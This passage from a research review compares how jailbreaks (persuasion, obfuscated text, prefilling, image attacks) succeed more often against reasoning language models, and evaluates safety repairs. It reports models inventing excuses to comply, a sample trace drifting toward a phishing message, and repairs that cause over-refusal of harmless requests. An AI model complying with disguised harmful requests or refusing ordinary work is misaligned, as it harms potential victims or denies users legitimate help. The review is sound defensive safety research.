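| PAP | 85.6% | 73.1% | 90.4% | 84.0% | 87.5% | 87.7% |
| ArtPrompt | 46.4% | 40.0% | 58.1% | 39.6% | 36.0% | 28.5% |

Reasoning barely changed how often models refused plain requests, but it lowered refusals in eight of the nine adversarial comparisons. In the ninth, PAP on the DeepSeek models, the refusal counts differ by one request. The DeepSeek columns are weaker evidence because they compare two separately trained models.

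Some of the drop may come from better comprehension. FlipAttack and ArtPrompt obscure the text of the request, so a model must decipher it before answering. Reasoning could help with that, and a confused reply may have counted as a refusal. PAP relies on persuasion and leaves the text readable, so its smaller drops, 12.5 points for Qwen3-8B and 6.3 for GLM-4.6, are better evidence that reasoning weakened refusal itself.

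Wu and colleagues call the wider pattern "alignment collapse", but they measure it mainly on mathematics and logic problems:

alignment loss rate = (accuracy on normal problems − accuracy with distracting text) / accuracy on normal problems

Wrapping competition problems in a story lowered Qwen3-14B's accuracy from 31.7% to 28.8% without reasoning and from 49.2% to 32.9% with it, relative losses of 9% and 33%. The model still solved more of the story-wrapped problems with reasoning than without, so "collapse" describes a relative loss.

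Wu and colleagues attribute the weaker refusals to attention dilution. When a model generates a token, its attention weights over the earlier tokens sum to 1, so a longer trace leaves less for the prompt. If every token scored equally, a 100-token prompt would get half the attention after 100 tokens of reasoning and 2.4% after 4,000, but real models can give important tokens much higher scores. Dilution should also weaken refusals of plain requests, yet those refusal rates stayed near 100%, possibly because the traces were shorter. When they repeated the prompt after the trace, Qwen3-8B regained all the refusals it had lost under ArtPrompt, about a fifth of those lost under FlipAttack and almost none of those lost under PAP. Dilution may therefore matter for some attacks, but it can't be the general explanation.

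Other models become less safe on both kinds of prompt. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) reports a baseline safety score of 99.8% for Pangu-Embedded-7B and 75.0% for its reasoning version. Under attack, safety also fell by 20–45% more in the reasoning models than in the non-reasoning models.

### Models that also read images

Multimodal models, which take images as well as text, provide more before-and-after pairs. In *Think in Safety*, Lou, Li and colleagues (2025) compared seven reasoning models with the models they were built from. Two of the three benchmarks place harmful content in images, and the third, JailBreaKV, pairs text attacks with images.

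| Reasoning model | FigStep | MM-SafetyBench | JailBreaKV |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-CoT | 55.8% → 84.8% | 38.5% → 72.3% | 5.7% → 33.6% |
| Mulberry-Llama | 55.8% → 67.4% | 38.5% → 64.7% | 5.7% → 13.2% |
| LlamaV-o1 | 55.8% → 59.4% | 38.5% → 53.9% | 5.7% → 13.6% |
| R1-Onevision | 67.2% → 72.2% | 66.5% → 79.6% | 12.5% → 32.1% |
| Kimi-VL-Thinking | 80.4% → 87.0% | 47.7% → 61.5% | 22.5% → 33.9% |
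| LMM-R1 | 66.3% → 69.8% | 66.2% → 68.2% | 12.1% → 18.2% |
| MM-Eureka | 71.4% → 72.2% | 59.6% → 60.1% | 15.0% → 11.8% |

The attack success rate rose in 20 of the 21 comparisons, and the average increase across all 21 was 11.5 points. Many of the original models were already easy to attack, so training mostly reduced resistance that was already weak. Images don't account for the change, since R1-Onevision's rate on MM-SafetyBench was still 16.8 points above that of its starting model when Lou and colleagues replaced the images with written captions.

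In *SafeMLRM*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o-mini to rate the harm in responses to plain and adversarial versions of requests from MM-SafetyBench, on a scale from 0 to 5. The table averages these scores over ten subjects.

| Reasoning model | Plain, before | Plain, after | Adversarial, before | Adversarial, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Onevision | 1.52 | 3.62 | 3.60 | 4.24 |
| Mulberry-LLaVA | 1.67 | 3.41 | 3.79 | 3.69 |
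| Mulberry-Llama | 2.26 | 1.99 | 2.55 | 3.44 |

Mulberry-Llama became slightly safer on plain requests but much less safe on adversarial ones. For illegal activity, its score stayed at 0.10 on plain requests but rose from 0.76 to 3.38 on adversarial ones. A developer who tested only plain requests would have missed this problem. Mulberry-LLaVA changed in the opposite way, perhaps because its starting model already gave very harmful answers to adversarial prompts.

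MM-Eureka and LMM-R1, both trained with rule-based reinforcement learning, changed least in Lou and colleagues' comparison. That fits the smaller losses Cho and colleagues found with reinforcement learning, but the pattern doesn't hold for every model. Fang and colleagues found that the score for plain requests about illegal activity rose from 0.04 to 2.23 in a version of MM-Eureka built on a Qwen model.

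Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) reported the largest increase, in *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away*. On Hades, a set of image-based attacks, the success rate was 19.1% against Qwen2.5-VL and 69.1% against R1-Onevision. They sampled three responses per prompt and counted an attack as successful if any trace or answer was harmful. If the three responses were independent, a 32% chance of harm in each would produce the 69.1%.

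### Whether a disguise compounds over a trace

Step-level drift could explain why reasoning might make disguises more effective. A disguise makes a request look less harmful at the start, so the model treats it as innocent in its first steps and builds on that reading in later ones. A chat model simply answers, whereas a reasoning model may also write many sentences that support the disguise. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* proposes this kind of gradual reframing but doesn't test it.

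The evidence for the first link, lower perceived harm, is mixed. Yang and colleagues suggest this link because their SafeToken intervention, which acts at the start of the trace, worked less well on adversarial prompts than on plain ones, but they didn't measure perceived harm under attack. *HARC* found a weaker harmfulness signal under only some jailbreaks. In most of the unsafe WildJailbreak cases that Mao and colleagues analysed, the model had recognised the harm in its trace. *Safety in Batches?* (2026) describes an attack under which Qwen3-8B recognised a harmful question, considered refusing and still answered. Many disguised prompts must therefore work in some other way, perhaps by giving the model a reason to continue.

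Ghosal and colleagues tested how early reasoning steps affect later ones. A classifier scored each step, and when the score fell below a threshold, their system inserted a brief reminder to think safely. It did this only in the first few steps. Attack success rates dropped sharply within three steps, and the rest of the trace usually stayed safe. Without a reminder, even the safest of 20 sampled next steps scored below the threshold on average, consistent with the low recovery rates that Zhang and colleagues measured.

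Early steps clearly can redirect what follows, but Ghosal and colleagues didn't test reminders placed only in later steps, so their results don't show that early ones work better. The reminder also does more than remove the innocent reading, because it brings up safety. Prompting the model to think again without mentioning safety had little effect.

None of these studies took the same request in plain and disguised form and tracked how harmful the model perceived each version to be as it reasoned. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* leaves open whether attacks steer a model early in its reasoning or whether longer reasoning helps it resist them.

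### Attacks that reasoning helps to resist

Reasoning sometimes makes a model more resistant to adversarial prompts. *Safety in Batches?* reports that turning reasoning on in Qwen3-8B lowered the success rate of two attacks by about 17 to 18 percentage points. Both attacks combine a harmful question with other questions. Wu and colleagues found that the same model refused less often with reasoning on, so whether reasoning strengthens or weakens resistance can depend on the type of attack.

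Young (2025), in *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale*, found a larger benefit from reasoning in multi-turn conversations. An attacking model pursued 100 harmful goals against each target, adapting to its replies in up to five turns. It achieved 97% of the goals against Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and 42% against the reasoning model Kimi K2 Thinking. Young treats this as a test of reasoning on the same architecture, but Moonshot trained the two models differently after pretraining, so their safety training may differ too. DeepSeek-V3.1 both ran the attacks and judged the results, and its judgments agreed only moderately with Llama Guard's (κ = 0.54).

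Young suggests that studies find harm from reasoning when they use attacks designed for reasoning models, and benefits when they use general attacks. Wu and colleagues' results don't fit this explanation, because the three attacks in their comparison are general.

Reasoning can also reveal risks that are easy to miss. On SIUO, a test where a model must combine an image and a question to detect the danger, Kimi-VL-Thinking scored 35.9% for safety, against 25.0% for its starting model. It was the only one of the seven models Lou and colleagues compared to improve. R1-Onevision's score, for example, fell from 29.9% to 17.3%.

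### Fewer successful jailbreaks, more detailed answers

Lu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Really Reduce Harmfulness from Jailbreaking?*, argue that reasoning can make jailbreaks rarer and more damaging at the same time. They define the harm of an answer covering K topics as

H = f₁h₁ + f₂h₂ + … + f_K h_K

where f is how dangerous a topic is and h is how much detail the answer gives. For a given attack, V is the share of the content the model considers safe to produce that people would consider harmful. The expected harm is then

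expected harm = V × average harm within that harmful share

Reasoning lowers the jailbreak rate (V) if it helps the model notice more harmful content, but it raises the average harm of a successful jailbreak (h) if the answers become more detailed. Expected harm is V × h. Suppose V falls from 0.4 to 0.2. If h rises from 3 to 5, expected harm falls from 1.2 to 1.0. If h rises from 3 to 7, expected harm increases to 1.4, even though jailbreaks are less common.

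The proof that V falls depends on strong assumptions. Lu and colleagues assume that reasoning can move content from "safe" to "dangerous" in the model's judgement but never back, and that the content removed at each step is more often harmful than the content the model started with. These assumptions rule out self-jailbreaking. The proof assumes that reasoning improves the model's judgement, so it isn't evidence that reasoning does so.

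The experiments give the claim modest support. Lu and colleagues compared three reasoning models with similar chat models under four attacks. The reasoning model answered fewer prompts in 11 of the 12 comparisons, but seven of those differences were under 3 points. In the other comparison, the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview answered 68.2% and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct only 7.8%, enough to make the reasoning models' average across all 12 slightly higher. By contrast, prompting chat models to reason step by step lowered the share answered in every model tested.

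To measure detail, Lu and colleagues had judges choose the more harmful and specific of two answers. Human judges chose OpenAI's o1 over GPT-4o by a ratio of 1.73, equivalent to about 63 wins in 100. Language-model judges also rated the reasoning model more harmful in eight of nine comparisons, often by a small margin. On the usual five-point scale, however, o1 received the worst score less often than GPT-4o under Lu and colleagues' own attack (71.2% of responses, compared with 87.7%).

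## What repairs restore, and what they cost

Repairs can test explanations of why refusals fail. If a model complies because it makes excuses in its reasoning, a successful repair should make those excuses rarer or stop them from leading to harmful answers. If refusals fail because the reasoning drifts, training the model to recover should help more than training it on more examples of flawless refusals.

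### Mixing in fifty safety examples

Yong and Bach took their safety examples from STAR-1, whose reasoning traces apply published usage policies before giving a safe answer. They mixed a random sample into the s1.1 data and repeated the fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from the start. With 50 safety examples, under 5% of the mix, the attack success rate on StrongReject was 4.9%, compared with 80.2% without them.

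About 37% of the repaired model's safe responses still contained an excuse, which allows a rough estimate of how often an excuse led to harm. If the 37% applies to the 313 StrongReject requests, the model made an excuse but still answered safely about 110 times. It gave only about 15 harmful answers, so at most 12% of its traces with an excuse ended in a harmful answer. The original s1.1-7B gave about 251 harmful answers and 62 safe ones. Even if all the safe answers followed an excuse and only 20% of the harmful ones did, the lowest share for any model in the study, 45% of its traces with an excuse would have ended in a harmful answer.

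The repair therefore greatly reduced how often the model complied after making an excuse. It may or may not have made excuses rarer, since nobody has reported how many of the original model's refusals contained one. A monitor that flagged every excuse would flag more than a third of this model's safe responses.

The repair worked less well on disguised requests. On WildJailbreak, the attack success rate fell from 90.7% to 19.7%. When Yong and Bach repeated the experiment with a Llama model, the rate fell from 81.7% to 8.1% on StrongReject and from 94.1% to 24.6% on WildJailbreak. Using all of STAR-1 lowered the Llama rates only slightly further, to 7.8% and 21.4%, probably because the requests in the added examples are not disguised either.

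The repaired models were better at resisting prefilling, an attack that supplies the opening words of a compliant reply. The attack succeeded against the repaired s1.1-7B in 14.6% of cases, down from 92.1%. The model usually recovered from the compliant opening, even though the safety examples contained no mistakes to recover from.

### Training on corrected mistakes

Zhu and colleagues found that other safety data lacked examples of reasoning that goes wrong and is then corrected, so AdvChain supplies them. A stronger model takes a safe reasoning trace and inserts a passage that moves towards compliance, followed by another that rejects it. The table shows an invented example in which the request is for a message that would trick a pensioner into revealing her bank password. Each part has a harm score from 1 to 5.

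| Part of the trace | Text | Harm score |
|---|---|---|
| Safe start | This message would be used for fraud. | 1 |
| Drift | But it could be for a fraud-awareness class, so a realistic version might help. I could make it look like an urgent notice from the bank. | 4 |
| Correction | The user never mentioned a class. I made that up, and the message would work just as well on a real victim. | 1 |
| Safe ending | I should decline and offer to explain how to spot such messages. | 1 |

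The training set has 800 traces of this kind. In another 200, the model makes the opposite mistake of starting to refuse a harmless request, then notices that the request is harmless and helps. The table compares the results for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. In the "Inserted turn" test, another model adds a turn towards compliance to a trace that had ended in refusal.

| Safety training | Examples | WildJailbreak, adversarial | Inserted turn | Over-refusal on XSTest |
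|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 26.0% | 74.7% | 16.8% |
| STAR-1 | 1,000 | 17.3% | 54.7% | 42.0% |
| RealSafe-R1 | About 15,000 | 4.8% | 14.7% | 66.4% |
| AdvChain | 1,000 | 9.0% | 9.3% | 18.0% |

AdvChain nearly eliminated the effect of the inserted turn and hardly raised over-refusal. It also reduced reasoning ability only slightly, lowering scores by at most 2.0 percentage points across two models and three tests of mathematics and programming.

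The comparison with STAR-1 doesn't establish that the corrections caused AdvChain's better results. The turns inserted in the test closely resemble AdvChain's training data, because a stronger model wrote both by the same kind of rewriting. RealSafe-R1 did almost as well on that test after training on many ordinary safe traces. The low over-refusal may come from the 200 harmless requests alone, which Zhu and colleagues took from a companion set to STAR-1. A fairer control would add the same requests, with ordinary helpful traces, to STAR-1.

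AdvChain also trains the model on the whole trace, including the drift, so it makes the mistake more probable along with the correction. Self-ReSET, by Zhang and colleagues, avoids this by using reinforcement learning on the model's own mistakes:

1. The model responds to training prompts while a classifier checks the trace at every token.
2. If the trace becomes unsafe, the software cuts it at the first flagged token and stores the opening.
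3. The model later continues from the stored opening. It earns a reward of 1 if the final answer is safe and 0 otherwise.
4. On harmless prompts, it earns the reward only if it gives a safe answer without refusing.

New mistakes replace the oldest ones in the store, so the model practises on errors it still makes. Zhang and colleagues compared this method with DAPO, the same reinforcement learning algorithm without the unsafe openings. The table shows the share of safe responses, so higher is better.

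| Model | StrongReject, before | DAPO | Self-ReSET | WildJailbreak, before | DAPO | Self-ReSET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 40.1% | 95.6% | 97.5% | 48.1% | 70.5% | 91.3% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 51.4% | 99.3% | 98.0% | 48.8% | 87.8% | 94.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 95.2% | 99.5% | 100.0% | 56.0% | 82.8% | 95.1% |

Practice at recovery made almost no difference on plain requests, because ordinary reinforcement learning had already restored nearly all refusals. The practice added 7 to 21 points on adversarial prompts. Some of the training prompts came from WildJailbreak, but the gain was also 14 to 16 points on FORTRESS, which supplied none. A lack of practice at recovering may therefore explain much of the weakness to disguised requests, but not compliance with plain ones.

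Part of the gain could come from extra training on difficult prompts, since the store contains only requests that the model handled badly. Replaying those requests without the unsafe openings would test this. The source of the openings does seem to matter. RECAP, a similar method that uses fixed openings prepared in advance, produced safe responses 80.2% of the time for Qwen3-8B on WildJailbreak, slightly less often than DAPO. Self-ReSET still often failed when an attack supplied a trace that gradually played down the harm. In those cases, the two distilled models gave safe responses only 23.5% and 37% of the time with Self-ReSET, and at most 3% with DAPO.

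### Rewriting the model's own reasoning

Chain-of-Guardrail, by Mao and colleagues, also builds its safety data from the model's own traces. In one version, the model rewrites its risk analysis and response plan, which removes the excuses. In the other, the model keeps the original trace and adds a check at the end. The researchers then fine-tune the model on the results, using 15,000 harmful prompts.

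For Qwen3-8B, the attack success rate on WildJailbreak fell from 38.8% to 9.2% with rewriting and to 8.0% with the added check. Removing the excuses was therefore unnecessary for that model, which is consistent with the excuses that remained in the repaired s1.1-7B. Rewriting worked better for Qwen3-32B, lowering the rate from 35.2% to 3.2%, while the added check lowered it to 8.8%.

Mao and colleagues also tested whether the model should learn to reproduce the flawed trace that comes before the check. Their main method trains the model to produce only the check and the final answer. The paper labels the two versions inconsistently, but the better results match its main results. If those are from the main method, training the model to reproduce the flawed trace as well raised the rate on WildJailbreak from 8.0% to 22.4%. This supports the concern about AdvChain, although AdvChain still had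 good results.

The main tests of Chain-of-Guardrail did not include harmless requests. Since all the training prompts were harmful, over-refusal is a particular concern.

### Intervening at the start of the trace

SafePath fine-tunes a model to begin every trace with "Let's think about safety first". Yang and colleagues instead add an artificial token, SafeToken, to the end of every prompt. They train only the token's embedding, a list of about 4,000 numbers, and leave the model's weights unchanged. The table compares both methods with STAR-1, SafeChain, and inserting the SafePath phrase without training.

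| Model and repair | StrongReject (plain) | WildJailbreak (adversarial) | Over-refusal on XSTest | Accuracy on MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **R1-Distill-Llama-8B** | 37.3% | 50.8% | 5.2% | 75.2% |
| SafeChain | 33.6% | 37.3% | 3.6% | 72.6% |
| Inserted phrase | 10.5% | 29.8% | 22.4% | 67.4% |
| SafePath | 2.6% | 0.8% | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| STAR-1 | 0.3% | 7.8% | 25.2% | 76.6% |
| SafeToken | 2.2% | 23.2% | 11.6% | 75.2% |
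| **Qwen3-8B** | 5.8% | 39.8% | 1.6% | 79.6% |
| SafeChain | 38.3% | 40.1% | 4.8% | 81.8% |
| Inserted phrase | 0.3% | 18.4% | 6.0% | 82.4% |
| SafePath | 1.9% | 14.7% | 9.2% | 78.2% |
| STAR-1 | 0.0% | 5.5% | 44.8% | 83.6% |
| SafeToken | 0.0% | 16.4% | 11.2% | 82.8% |

No repair was best on every measure. STAR-1 gave both models the lowest or second-lowest attack success rates, but Qwen3-8B refused 44.8% of harmless requests after this repair. Compared with STAR-1, SafeToken caused less over-refusal and restored nearly all refusals of plain harmful requests, but it left both models more vulnerable to adversarial prompts.

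Neither SafeToken nor the inserted phrase changes the model's weights, so these models must still have had the ability to refuse. SafePath, which trains the model on the same phrase, is harder to interpret. In the Llama model, it produced far more refusals of every kind than inserting the phrase did, so the training must have changed more than the opening words. In Qwen3-8B, the two had similar effects.

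SafeThink, a system from Ghosal and colleagues, inserts the reminder "Wait, think safely" when a classifier scores an early reasoning step as unsafe. With reminders allowed in the first one to three steps, the attack success rate on JailBreaKV fell from 63.3% to 5.7% for the multimodal model LlamaV-o1.

The method also compared well with simpler defences. The table shows averages over five multimodal models, with accuracy measured on MathVista, a set of mathematical problems with images.

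| Defence | Attack success rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.0% | 63.5% |
| Empty trace | 31.1% | 54.4% |
| Fixed safety phrase | 31.8% | 60.9% |
| SafeThink | 5.3% | 63.5% |

In the multimodal models, removing the trace left 71% of the original attack success rate, whereas in the R1-Distill models an empty trace had stopped almost all harmful answers to plain requests. Many adversarial prompts must therefore work without the written reasoning, at least in the multimodal models. A reminder early in the trace still prevented most of the harm, so reasoning can help prevent harmful answers even when it did not cause them.

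Two details make SafeThink's results less certain. Ghosal and colleagues chose the reminder using 500 samples from the same four benchmarks they tested it on. Their main results also leave out harmless requests that sound harmful, which an unnecessary reminder might make the model refuse.

### Safety data that made a model less safe

In the larger table above, SafeChain made R1-Distill-Llama-8B slightly safer but Qwen3-8B much less safe on plain requests. Other groups also found that SafeChain made Qwen3 models less safe, though the changes were smaller. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, unsafe responses from Qwen3-8B rose from 4.8% to 15.4%. Zhu and colleagues found a rise from 9.5% to 21.0% for Qwen3-4B after training on 1,000 SafeChain examples.

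The source of the data is a likely explanation. SafeChain sampled five responses from R1-Distill-Llama-70B to each of 50,000 WildJailbreak prompts, and kept a prompt only if Llama Guard judged all five responses safe. This removed many of the requests that the teacher handled badly, but it didn't check whether the remaining traces teach refusal, and they still came from a model that often complied. Fine-tuning on them may make any model behave more like the teacher, which is an improvement for a model that rarely refuses and a loss for one that usually does.

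### The safety tax

Researchers call a loss of reasoning ability after safety training the "safety tax". Estimates of its size differ even for the same repair on the same model. Yang and colleagues found that STAR-1 raised Qwen3-8B's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 40.0% to 46.7%. Mao and colleagues found that it lowered the score from 77.5% to 71.3%, and Zhang and colleagues found a drop from 60.0% to 46.0%.

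AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the rise is just two more correct answers, apparently in a single run. The two falls are averages over 8 and 16 runs, so they deserve more weight. Yang and colleagues also found a drop in accuracy, but on science questions, where STAR-1 lowered Qwen3-8B's GPQA score from 53.5% to 42.9%.

Zhang and colleagues provide the best comparison of methods. The table shows changes in percentage points on MATH500, followed by those on AIME.

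| Training | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAR-1 | −2.9 / −2.9 | −1.6 / +2.7 | −8.1 / −14.0 |
| SafeChain | −1.3 / −5.4 | −5.0 / −6.9 | −7.2 / −21.0 |
| DAPO | +0.2 / −1.7 | +0.5 / +2.1 | +0.1 / 0.0 |
| Self-ReSET | +0.1 / +1.0 | +0.3 / +2.7 | +0.2 / +2.3 |

The loss of reasoning ability was largest when Qwen3-8B learned from another model's traces. DeepSeek-R1 generated the traces in STAR-1, and one of its distilled models generated those in SafeChain, so both sets were closer to what the R1-Distill models already produced than to Qwen3-8B's own output. Reinforcement learning caused almost no loss, which agrees with Chen and colleagues' finding that learning from a model's own current responses causes less forgetting.

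Chain-of-Guardrail, in which the model being repaired also writes the corrections, supports the same conclusion. Qwen3-8B's AIME score stayed at 77.5% with the added check and fell to 76.3% with rewriting. Self-written corrections did not fully prevent the loss in reasoning performance, though. Qwen3-32B lost 3 to 4 points on GPQA with either version.

The loss of reasoning ability seems to depend more on the training text than on refusal itself, because DAPO and Self-ReSET trained models to refuse without lowering these scores.

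### More refusals without more deliberation

*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* tested whether defences improve a model's judgement or only make it refuse more. Ri and colleagues found that methods applied while the model runs either did little or reduced harmful answers but also made the model refuse more harmless requests. Methods that retrain the model caused larger changes in the same direction. Neither kind made the reasoning more likely to change the outcome, and the run-time methods weakened the few signs that it ever did.

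A shift towards refusal can still be selective. STAR-1 lowered R1-Distill-Llama-8B's attack success rate on StrongReject from 37.3% to 0.3%. To achieve the same drop by refusing at random, the model would have to refuse about 99% of the requests it would otherwise answer, including harmless ones. With STAR-1, it refused 25.2% of the harmless requests in XSTest. The repaired model must therefore be using some ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, even if the repair only moved the point at which it starts to refuse.

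Self-ReSET is the clearest evidence that a repair can do more than this. It made R1-Distill-Qwen-7B much safer on adversarial prompts and raised the share of harmless XSTest requests the model answered from 91.2% to 96.4%. Its reward for answering harmless prompts probably helped, since DAPO used the same reward and also raised the share, to 95.2%. For Qwen3-8B, Self-ReSET lowered the share slightly, from 98.8% to 96.4%.

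Nearly all of these tests state the harmful aim somewhere in the prompt, even when they disguise it. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 widely used models. They were safe on every harmful request stated outright in a short prompt, but on only 52–60% on average when they had to infer the aim from scattered parts. Those models had not gone through the repairs described here, but repaired models may well share the weakness, because training on requests with an obvious aim gives a model little practice at refusing an aim it has to infer.

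### Which repairs distinguish the accounts

Most of the repairs would work whichever account of the weakened refusals is correct. Training on safety examples changes weights throughout the model, so it could prevent an excuse for complying, a slow drift away from refusal, an early commitment to comply or a late loss of refusal. The same is true of STAR-1, Chain-of-Guardrail and the 700 examples that Cliff-as-a-Judge selects. The Safety-Direction Penalty acts on a single direction, but that direction could matter at any point in a response.

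Repairs that leave the weights unchanged do more to narrow down the possible explanations. SafeToken and the inserted phrase, like the one-word prefix test, are hard to reconcile with the idea that reasoning training destroyed the components needed for refusal. They also count against a strict version of the refusal cliff, in which the closing tokens suppress refusal whatever came before. They can't show which of the other explanations is right, because a cautious opening could determine the outcome directly, make excuses less likely, or start the trace further from harm.

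The comparison between DAPO and Self-ReSET comes closest to isolating drift. It suggests that models can learn to refuse plain requests without practising recovery, but that this practice helps when a request is disguised. The most informative result on excuses comes from the repaired s1.1-7B, which kept writing them but usually refused anyway.

The shared-components account predicts that restoring refusals will always weaken reasoning, but reinforcement learning restored them with almost no loss in reasoning. A weaker version of the account is still possible, because the model could have learned to refuse through different components. Repeating Yan and colleagues' neuron test on a model before and after Self-ReSET would show whether refusal had moved to different components.

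Testing a version of SafeThink that adds its reminder only in the last few steps would also help show when refusal is lost. The late reminder should work much less well than an early one if the opening steps settle the outcome, and at least as well if refusal is lost only at the end.
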